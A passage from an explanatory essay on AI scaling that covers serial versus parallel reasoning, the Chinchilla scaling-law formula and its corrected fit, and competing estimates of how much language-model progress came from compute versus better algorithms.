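Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, extend this argument to many practical problems. They claim that progress in reasoning, planning and physical simulation requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computing. They compare many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard one. The total work may be the same, but a solver can fill in many squares of the easy puzzles independently, while each square in the hard puzzle depends on others.

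In a 2025 experiment, neural networks learned to control a simulated humanoid body. A network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, even though the wider network had roughly a hundred times as many connections. In this case, four more layers helped more than a large amount of extra parallel work.

A process can take many steps without being sequential in the relevant sense. Diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, can take hundreds of steps. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a diffusion model whose noise-removing network is limited to TC0 can't solve problems beyond TC0, even with infinitely many steps. In practice, too, extra steps soon stop helping. Image quality leveled off at about 300 steps in one experiment, and a diffusion model for text did about equally well with 32 steps and 1,024.

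The hypothesis is more convincing for long simulations than for everyday reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that school mathematics is inherently sequential because a general version of it is as hard to shorten as Rule 110. But a typical school problem has perhaps ten steps, fewer than the number of layers in a large model, so the theory doesn't explain why a model would fail to answer it immediately. They acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases people meet even if the hardest cases are sequential, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

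If some work must be done in sequence, current hardware is poorly suited to that part. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) takes up this hypothesis and trains models that must process their input in order. It describes such training as close to a worst case for today's chips, which are idle for much of the time while they load data from memory and start small tasks.

### One long attempt or many short ones

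A model can generate 100,000 tokens as one long chain of thought or as a hundred separate attempts of 1,000 tokens each. The separate attempts suit the hardware much better because they can share each read of the parameters. A Rubin chip running a 576-billion-parameter model can generate at most 76 tokens a second for one conversation. At that speed, the long chain would take 22 minutes, while all hundred attempts could finish in about 13 seconds.

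Yet one long chain often gives better answers. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck on four sets of mathematics problems, from school competitions to olympiads. For the same number of tokens, longer chains consistently did better than majority voting, in which the model makes several attempts and gives the most common answer. In another 2025 experiment, on doctoral-level science questions, accuracy levelled off with voting but kept rising with longer chains until the model reached its limit on text length.

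Voting levels off because more attempts only make the most common answer more certain to win. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 30% of its attempts, the same wrong answer in 40%, and various other answers in the rest. With a thousand attempts, the wrong answer will almost certainly win the vote. In the long run, voting succeeds on exactly those questions where the model's most common answer is right.

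The result changes if someone or something can recognise a right answer. With ten attempts, the same model has a 97% chance of finding the right answer at least once. A finished Sudoku takes moments to check, and software can test a program or verify a formal proof. An essay or a medical diagnosis may have no such check, and then a right answer among ten is of little use because nobody knows which one it is. Even perfect checking can't help with a question the model never answers correctly. If a model scores 30% on a test because it always solves the same 30% of the questions, more attempts won't raise its score.

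Separate attempts also become impractical when a solution is long. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. A 50-step solution would take about 200 attempts on average, and a 200-step solution about 1.4 billion. If the model instead worked through the 200 steps in a single chain, and could detect and retry each wrong step, it would need only about 222 steps in all, because it could keep the steps it had already got right.

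## How much better does a language model get with more training compute alone?

Developers can use extra operations to train a larger model on more text with the same method, as well as to generate longer answers once a model is finished. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 13.5% would have a loss of 2, and one that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0.

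### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and summarised the results in one formula:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many words could follow a phrase like "She ordered the". The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited amount of training. These two terms make up the reducible loss. *A* and *B* set how large they are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

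Training takes about *C* = 6*ND* operations, so for a given *C* a larger model has to make do with less text. If developers make the model 1% larger and the text 1% shorter, the second term falls by about α% and the third rises by about β%. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the best balance, the two terms therefore keep the same ratio to each other and shrink at the same rate as compute grows. Combining this with *C* = 6*ND* gives

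$$L - E \propto C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues published exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the colours of the points in a chart, found that the published values fitted them badly, and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. Rounding the text exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse still. The published values also implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected values imply about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model it trained to test its findings.

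| | Published fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents (α, β) | 0.34, 0.28 | 0.3478, 0.3658 |
| Exponent on compute | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss left after 10 times the compute | 70% | 66% |
| Reducible loss left after 100 times the compute | 49% | 44% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | about 90 times | about 49 times |

Halving the reducible loss a second time would take another 49-fold increase in compute by the corrected fit, for a total of about 2,400 times the original compute. This assumes that the amount of training text also grows. Ten times the compute is enough to train a model with roughly three times as many parameters on roughly three times as many tokens. If Chinchilla's developers had kept its 1.4 trillion tokens and only enlarged the model, nearly half of its reducible loss would have remained, however large they made it.

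The reducible loss is also a small part of the total. The corrected formula puts Chinchilla's loss at about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to 1.92. The probability the model assigns to the right token, taken as a geometric average, would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%.

### Do the curves still hold?

Developers have changed their models and data in the several years since the Chinchilla experiments, so the exact exponents may no longer apply, but the general shape of the curve still seems to hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a predictable relationship across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warns that scaling laws are regularities that could break down beyond the range of past experience.

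The best recent evidence is a forecast that researchers recorded before they knew the outcome. Marin, a group that develops open models, trained a series of small models and used them to predict the loss of a much larger one, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one model in the series, the forecast was within 0.2% and took 300 times less compute than the large run. On a loss of about 2, that is an error of at most about 0.004, which is small compared with the 0.05 by which ten times more compute would lower Chinchilla's loss.

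Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports training runs that used a single recipe and from about 10^21 to 10^24 operations. By the company's own measurements, loss on private code fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and then 0.194 bits per byte, a unit that makes models with different tokens comparable. The last fall was less than half as large as the one before, and the same happened on research papers and mathematics. This could be an early sign of a floor, but Magic labels the runs only by their power of ten, so the increases in compute may not be equal.

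Forecasts of this kind can easily go wrong. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that an error in the fitted exponent matters more the further one extends the curve. If the exponent on compute is off by 0.01, for example, the predicted reducible loss is off by 7% after a thousandfold increase in compute and by 15% after a millionfold increase. The floor *E* is also uncertain, and an error in it can look like an error in the exponent. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in a popular shortcut, in which researchers train models of several sizes with the same compute, fit a parabola to their losses and take its lowest point as the best size. The paper traces forecast errors to poorly chosen training runs and finds signs of such problems in well-known studies.

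The Chinchilla formula itself may need changing. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a modified version on several collections of training runs. In one collection, the two did about equally well on the most distant runs when fitted to the full set, but when they were fitted to a sparser, L-shaped selection, the Chinchilla formula's error was six times as large.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits another modified formula to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicts the losses of models up to 20 times larger, some of which saw the same text as many as 64 times. The typical error was about 8% of the loss, which the paper calls a clean transfer. That may be good enough for deciding how to spend a budget, but it is larger than the entire improvement the corrected formula predicts from increasing Chinchilla's compute tenfold. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes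 that regular curves appear even in models of a few million parameters if researchers tune each model rigorously, but it advises care in extending the curves.

For the most capable models, the public evidence is harder to interpret. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of the company's pretrained models on a fixed set of text they had not seen in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. These numbers are lower than Chinchilla's because the text is different. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as company code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes the figures as proof that pretraining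 has not levelled off. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded with a falling curve for his own company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

But both companies plot loss against time, and their methods and data changed over that time. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the steep fall of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute together. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the compute used to train the closed frontier models of 2026, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from compute alone.

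### From lower loss to better answers

The size of a change in a language model's loss is only a rough guide to its practical importance. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, took about the same training compute as Chinchilla but used much less text. By the corrected formula, Gopher's loss should be 2.00, only 0.03 above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. The formula may be slightly off for models this large, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to smaller ones, but the gap in loss was probably small.

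A small drop in loss can matter a great deal because the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens don't decide whether an answer is right. Suppose a model writes a 500-token solution that depends on five tokens, such as the choice of a method and the results of four sums. If the model's probability for each of the five rises from 10% to 90%, its chance of getting all five right rises from 1 in 100,000 to 59%, but the average loss falls by only 0.022. The loss could fall by the same amount if the model got slightly better at predicting commas and common words, which wouldn't make the solution more likely to be correct.

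*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) makes a similar objection to forecasting from the average loss, which hides differences between tokens. It also questions whether any one simple formula describes every task, and instead uses a neural network to predict task scores from the losses on individual tokens. Yet the average is often a good guide. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, small models with the same loss did about equally well on tasks, whether they were trained on repeated text or on paraphrases. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, relates accuracy directly to training compute, without using the loss. It finds that the logarithm of a model's accuracy follows a simple power law in compute, provided the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed.

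The relationship is much weaker when models differ in their later training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss on OpenAI's chart, though they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the first stage. Some of the flat stretch could be an artefact, because OpenAI's newer models divide text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens has a higher loss per token even if it predicts the text equally well. It is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. Still, Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that writing out a chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss at all.

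### Why some abilities seem to appear suddenly

As developers scale up a series of models, the loss usually falls smoothly, but the score on a particular task can stay near zero for much of the series and then rise quickly. Some researchers see this rise as a real and unpredictable change in the model, while others think it comes mostly from the scoring method.

The scoring method can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and three successively larger models get 50%, 80% and 95% of the tokens right. Scored by token, they improve steadily. If only perfect answers count, their scores are 0.1%, 11% and 60%, assuming errors are independent. Multiple-choice scoring can also hide progress. A model may raise its probability for the right option from 20% to 30% while a wrong option falls from 40% to 35%. It still picks the wrong option and scores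 nothing, but once a little more training puts the right option ahead, it gets full marks.

Marin's models show this on real tests. Below about 10^21 training operations, accuracy stays near chance even though the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. The team therefore predicts the probabilities from training compute first, then converts them into accuracy using an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. This method requires existing models whose probabilities and accuracy are both known, so it is less helpful for forecasting an ability that no model has yet shown.

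A smoother score makes progress easier to see, but the jump still matters to people who need a complete answer. A computer program that is 95% correct may not run, and one false step invalidates a proof. These people can get nothing useful from one model and a great deal from the next, even if the underlying ability improved gradually.

Pachocki argues that abilities appear suddenly at particular levels of loss. He says GPT-4 could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively at a loss of 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. But he matched the abilities to the levels afterwards, using a handful of models that also differed in their later training. As thezvi notes, lower loss and better mathematics may go together because everything was improving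 at the same time. The evidence shows that people failed to predict these abilities, but it doesn't show that the abilities arose abruptly.

### Is the return on compute poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling laws are much less impressive than they look when plotted as straight lines. His case, set out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), starts from charts that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. In those experiments, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute. In the fitted law, loss was proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is compute, so halving the loss meant doubling the compute twenty times. If accuracy is one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, whereas computer scientists rarely see powers above three in methods they consider practical. Ord told 80,000 Hours that two more halvings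 would probably be unachievable, since each would require another millionfold increase in compute.

Ord's figure of a million and the Chinchilla formula's 49 differ mostly because Ord halves the total loss, including the part that no predictor could remove, while the 49 is for halving only the reducible loss. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla could never halve its total loss, because the loss cannot fall below 1.82. Such a floor would also make the Chinchilla curve flatten out faster than a power law, which Ord sees as a further bad sign. It seems unfair to count the unpredictability of text as a failure of the model. If we count only the reducible loss, the compute needed grows as about the 5.6th power of accuracy, which is still steep but far better than the twentieth power.

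The stronger objection to Ord is that loss is the wrong unit for measuring benefits. The five decisive tokens in the example above changed the loss by less than half as much as a tenfold increase in compute would reduce Chinchilla's, but they made the difference between near-certain failure and likely success. Small gains in accuracy per step also compound over long tasks. Raising that accuracy from 90% to 99% would let the 50-step solution succeed in three attempts out of five instead of about one in 200. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team behind that model also believes that small improvements in loss can cause disproportionately large changes in behaviour.

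Pachocki adds that progress should look slower as the loss approaches its unknown floor, while each small gain matters more. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 removes 10% of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.40, but 20% if it is 0.60. We can't tell from the formula whether removing 20% of the reducible loss is worth twice as much to users as removing 10%.

GPT-4.5 is awkward evidence for this view. OpenAI made it larger than its predecessors, and its loss fell to about the level of the later GPT-5.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI discontinued it even though its technical gains were in line with scaling laws. The decision may reflect the high cost of running a large model as much as any lack of ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies had found they could get comparable gains far more cheaply by training existing models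 to reason. It quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, who thought larger pretraining runs would become worthwhile again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

Ord accepts much of the reply. He grants that practical and financial benefits may grow much faster than the usual measures of quality. He also says investors could be right to pay for such an inefficient process, because there was a lot of room to increase spending and a system that could do half of all human work would be worth an enormous sum. Compute grew about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and each step brought a clear improvement. Ord argues that one would expect a clear improvement from 70 times the resources. His argument therefore counts against treating growth in compute as equal growth in intelligence, but it doesn't dispute that more compute helps when the method stays the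 same.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

People who expect compute to bring intelligence often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin". In Sutton's account, researchers usually work as if their computing power will stay the same, so they build in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but after some years the programs stop improving, and a simpler method that can use much faster machines overtakes them.

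His examples include chess and Go, where search and self-play beat programs based on human strategy. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models that took much more computation beat entries that relied on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but later replaced them with neural networks that learn what to look for.

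Sutton's claim is about which methods to choose. The losing programs in his examples could also have run on faster machines, but a speech recogniser with fixed, handwritten rules makes the same mistakes however fast it runs. Computing power made a difference when researchers had a method that could use it to improve performance, and Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to do this without limit. Some search and learning methods still work better than others. Sutton notes that modern vision systems have some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image. Researchers had to discover that this structure helped and that most of the earlier rules didn't.

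Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, but several leading researchers expect it to fall short. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, says that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects a return to research, "just with big computers". Both could accept Sutton's lesson and be looking for another general method that gets more out of the same hardware. Ord thinks such a method may exist, because people learn to think while reading far less than the whole internet.

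## How much of language models' progress came from better algorithms?

Developers increased their training compute and improved their methods over the same years, so we can't determine from a falling loss curve how much each contributed. Researchers separate the two by expressing an improvement in methods as an equivalent increase in compute. If a new method reaches a given loss with a tenth of the operations the old method needs, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. A model trained with the new method on 100 units of compute then does as well as one trained with the old method on 1,000, so researchers say its effective compute is 1,000 units.

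Because gains from compute and better methods multiply, researchers usually divide the credit on a logarithmic scale. If a model is trained with 100 times more compute and a new method that makes compute 10 times as effective, effective compute grows by a factor of 1,000, or three powers of ten. Two of those come from hardware and one from the method, so compute gets two thirds of the credit. This calculation works only if the method gives the same factor of 10 at every scale. Some methods help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones, and for these the split depends on the size of the run.

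### A fit to 231 models

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which uses published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The paper uses the general form of the Chinchilla formula and assumes that better methods make each parameter and each token more effective by a fixed percentage every year. It then fits these percentages to the models' losses on three standard collections of text. Its main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year.

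Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023, they calculated that better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. The researchers call the extrapolation naive and say that nothing in their data directly shows even a 10,000-fold gain, though other writers often quote the 22,000 figure. The result is also very sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of 7.5 months gives 22,000, while 8.4 months gives about 7,400. The ends of the 95% confidence interval, 4.5 and 14.3 months, give 17 million and 190.

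The estimate is so uncertain partly because newer models usually had both more compute and better methods, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress roughly tenfold.

The 231-model study also divides the improvement in the models' predictions using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, larger models and more text account for 81% of the improvement and better methods for 19%. Across the pairs of models compared, this increase in compute generally accounts for 60% to 95%. Most of the 19% comes from more efficient use of the training text, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. But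 the fit can't show whether that gain came from models that learn better or from better training text.

### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried a more direct method. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change from older to newer version | Compute-equivalent gain |
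|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers that enter each layer's calculation, rather than those that leave it | 1.87 |
| A newer rule for adjusting the parameters (AdamW) | 1.67 |
| A newer way to mark the position of each token | 1.44 |
| A newer mathematical function inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | less than 1.05 |

The combined gain from these improvements was smaller than the product of their separate gains. When the researchers reverted four components at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, compared with the 3.55 times expected from multiplying the separate results. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before 2017. The measured gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

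Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Anyone who tested each old part this way would then overestimate how much its replacement had contributed. Estimates of progress that multiply the gains from separate experiments probably have the same flaw.

The experiments leave out some improvements that are hard to test in a small model. Gundlach and colleagues took rough values for these from other research: a factor of 2 for models that use only a few of their sub-networks for each token, 3 for better training text and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Including these brings the total to only about 76, roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

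### Gains that grow with compute

The most likely explanation is that the largest improvements help much more in large training runs. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the reducible loss. The loss fell in proportion to *C*^−0.067 for the LSTM and *C*^−0.093 for the transformer, where *C* is training compute.

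By these fits, the LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much compute to halve its reducible loss, while the transformer needs about 1,700 times as much, so each halving makes the transformer's advantage 18 times larger. (Both designs improve more slowly here than Chinchilla did, possibly because the text and the way it was split into tokens were different.) The transformer is 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times as efficient at 2.5. The researchers estimate that it is 77 times as efficient at 2017 compute levels.

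The second scale-dependent improvement was a change in how developers divided their compute between parameters and text. Under an influential 2020 scaling law by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla formula, the developer would use roughly three times as much of each. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla division improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 operations, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24.

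These factors are less certain than they look because the formula uses the published Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to fit the original data badly. It is also unclear how many developers followed the older advice, so the correction may have saved less than the formula implies.

At the 2023 compute level of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from the LSTM to an early transformer contributed a factor of 352, the correction a factor of 3.7 and everything else a factor of 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. The first two account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, so most of the reconstructed progress came from two changes whose value depended on having a lot of compute.

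The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and would have taken about 2 × 10^17 operations to train, so the 2023 figures extend the curves about 65,000-fold. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% wider or narrower, and the curves still matched the measurements at 10^16 operations, the total would be between 485 and 35,860, a range that includes 22,000. More careful tuning might also improve the LSTM, since researchers have spent many years learning to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. But the test passages were only 128 tokens long, which may hide some of the transformer's advantage with long texts.

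The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is stronger than the evidence for any particular total. Gundlach and colleagues cite another team's estimate that the gain is 20 to 50 at about 10^19 operations, which fits between the small-scale and large-scale figures. The main outlier is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which puts the gain at only 7.2. But that estimate assumes that a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so it could hardly show the gain increasing much. The paper also tests versions of its main formula in which the exponents can change over time, and some fit the data about equally well, so its 231 models can't show whether the gains depend on scale.

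Scale dependence also makes the measured speed of progress depend on the reference method. Suppose a developer uses the same modern method every year and only buys more compute. The method, which spreads its parameters over many sub-networks, is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, but its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as the training runs get larger. A researcher who uses the LSTM as the reference would report rapid algorithmic progress, even though the developer's method did not change.

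The benefits were also much smaller for people with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, a decade of better algorithms may have been worth only a 20-fold increase in compute, less than the 32-fold increase Moore's law would give in that time.

### Why the best models are the largest

Statistical comparisons of more recent models attribute the best results mostly to compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the MMLU-Pro exam scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used release dates to estimate the value of methods that had spread through the field, and developers' identities to estimate the value of each company's private methods.

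With the date and developer held fixed, ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of a right answer by 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. In under two years, shared methods improved as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have improved performance, which would raise the same score to 67%. But the compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold, enough to raise a score of 20% to 82%. By this analysis, compute accounts for 77% of the performance of the best early model, Llama 2 70B, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the period.

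The compute figures for the newest models are uncertain because many companies no longer publish them. The percentages also don't separate out the effect of methods that all the models shared, such as the transformer, which was already standard in 2023. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the transformer is a large part of why ten times the compute helps so much. In that case, some of the 88% attributed to compute depends on the transformer, and developers would have gained much less by scaling up LSTMs instead.

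Methods make much more difference among smaller models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. After they accounted for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the differences in performance.

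Some of these efficiency gains may depend on compute that the analysis leaves out. Mertens and colleagues include the use of "teacher models" among company methods. A small model that learns from a larger model's answers benefits from the larger model's training, but their formula includes only the operations used for the small model.

They also tracked the smallest training run that reached a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro. The compute needed fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. A developer with constant compute could therefore have trained a better model at the end of the period than at the start, just by adopting the newer methods. This is evidence against the claim that capability grows only when computing power does.

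### How fast do methods improve?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader measure of performance, which combines 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It rates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The ratings are chosen so that the difference between the two predicts the model's score on that benchmark. Unlike the measure in the earlier study of 231 models, this one can include gains from training a model to reason.

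The effect of compute can be estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family used one training recipe at several sizes, so the differences within a family come mostly from compute. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 units of capability. The best models gained about 0.3 units a year beyond what compute explains. Achieving that gain through compute alone would take about six times as much each year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by an estimated factor of six annually.

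The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total. Slightly more than half of that would therefore have happened on fixed compute, whereas Mertens and colleagues' figures leave only 12% to 23% of the best models' performance for everything other than compute. But Ho and colleagues' result depends heavily on which Llama family they use. Compute made the least difference in the third family, so calculations based on it attribute more of the improvement to methods. Using each family alone gives an annual rate of 4, 5 or 20. Their full range for progress on fixed compute is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or 18% to 91% of the total, which is too wide to rule out Mertens and colleagues' figures.

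The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, the analysis identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with record-low compute, then measures how quickly that record fell. The median fall across capability levels was 16-fold per year, while weighting the levels by the author's judgement gave an average of about 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

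At some capability levels, the measurement starts from models like xAI's Grok, but these models don't seem to be the main reason for the high figures. Three capability levels that don't include them still show falls of 16- to 26-fold a year, according to the discussion of the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

| Source | What it compares | Fall in compute needed per year |
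|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstructed gains over an LSTM, at the growing scale of notable models | 2.1-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Models with the same loss on text | 2.7-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Exam scores, counting only methods shared across the field | about 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | The best models, after subtracting the effect of compute | about 6-fold |
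| MIRI | The cheapest model at each existing level | 16- to 60-fold |

The last row differs from the others largely because it measures something else. MIRI measures catch-up progress, or how little computing power a developer needs to reach a level that someone has already reached. The other rows measure an average improvement or an improvement in the best models. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the computing power needed for a fixed exam score fell about 7-fold a year for the major developers and 90-fold with small developers included, if the falls took about two years. MIRI's two figures lie between these rates, but the shared methods in Mertens and colleagues' data improved only about 3-fold a year.

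Catch-up figures are higher partly because they use the most efficient model available at each date, and that model tends to be more efficient when there are more to choose from. If the 41-fold spread between models followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the most efficient of 100 models would be about four times as efficient as the most efficient of ten. Adding more models would therefore look like progress even if the average method stayed the same. Newer models may also score higher partly because they were trained on questions similar to those in the tests, or because they use more compute on each answer.

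The estimated contribution of better algorithms can also depend on the level of performance chosen for the comparison, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains for image recognition. Early models could reach an easy level with a modest increase in compute, so better methods seem to have contributed little. An early method might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard level, so better methods then seem to explain almost all of the progress.

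Agreement between estimates is therefore less reassuring than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One is the statistical fit to language models' losses, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the third is based on how fast prices fell after adjusting for cheaper hardware. They could agree by coincidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that better training data may explain most of what researchers call algorithmic progress.

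### If compute stopped growing

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares two simple formulas for what might happen if training compute stopped growing. In the usual one, capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. In the other, capability is the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, so better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to take advantage of them.

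| Algorithms (*A*) | Compute (*T*) | Capability if *A* × *T* | Capability if min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The units are arbitrary. With compute fixed at 100, capability under the second formula cannot exceed 100², or 10,000. The improvement from 100 to 1,000 in the third row has no effect until compute also grows.

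The formulas give the same answer whenever *T* is at least as large as *A*, so if compute has always stayed ahead of algorithms, the record of the largest models can't show which formula is right. A better test is to run the newest methods with little compute, roughly as Gundlach and colleagues did. The methods were worth much less than at large scale, which counts against the first formula. But they still helped, and the experiments show no sudden stop like the one in the second formula, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as an extreme case.

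They also offer an explanation that is more hopeful for progress on fixed hardware. Developers expected compute to grow, so they looked for methods that would work well in large training runs. If developers expected it to stay fixed, they would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as many university researchers already do.

Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is small by current standards, so this suggests that algorithms for small models are still improving. But the result only measures how much faster developers can reach a level that OpenAI reached in 2019. It doesn't show that someone limited to the compute of 2019 could train a model as good as the best of 2026.

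### Can research effort replace compute?

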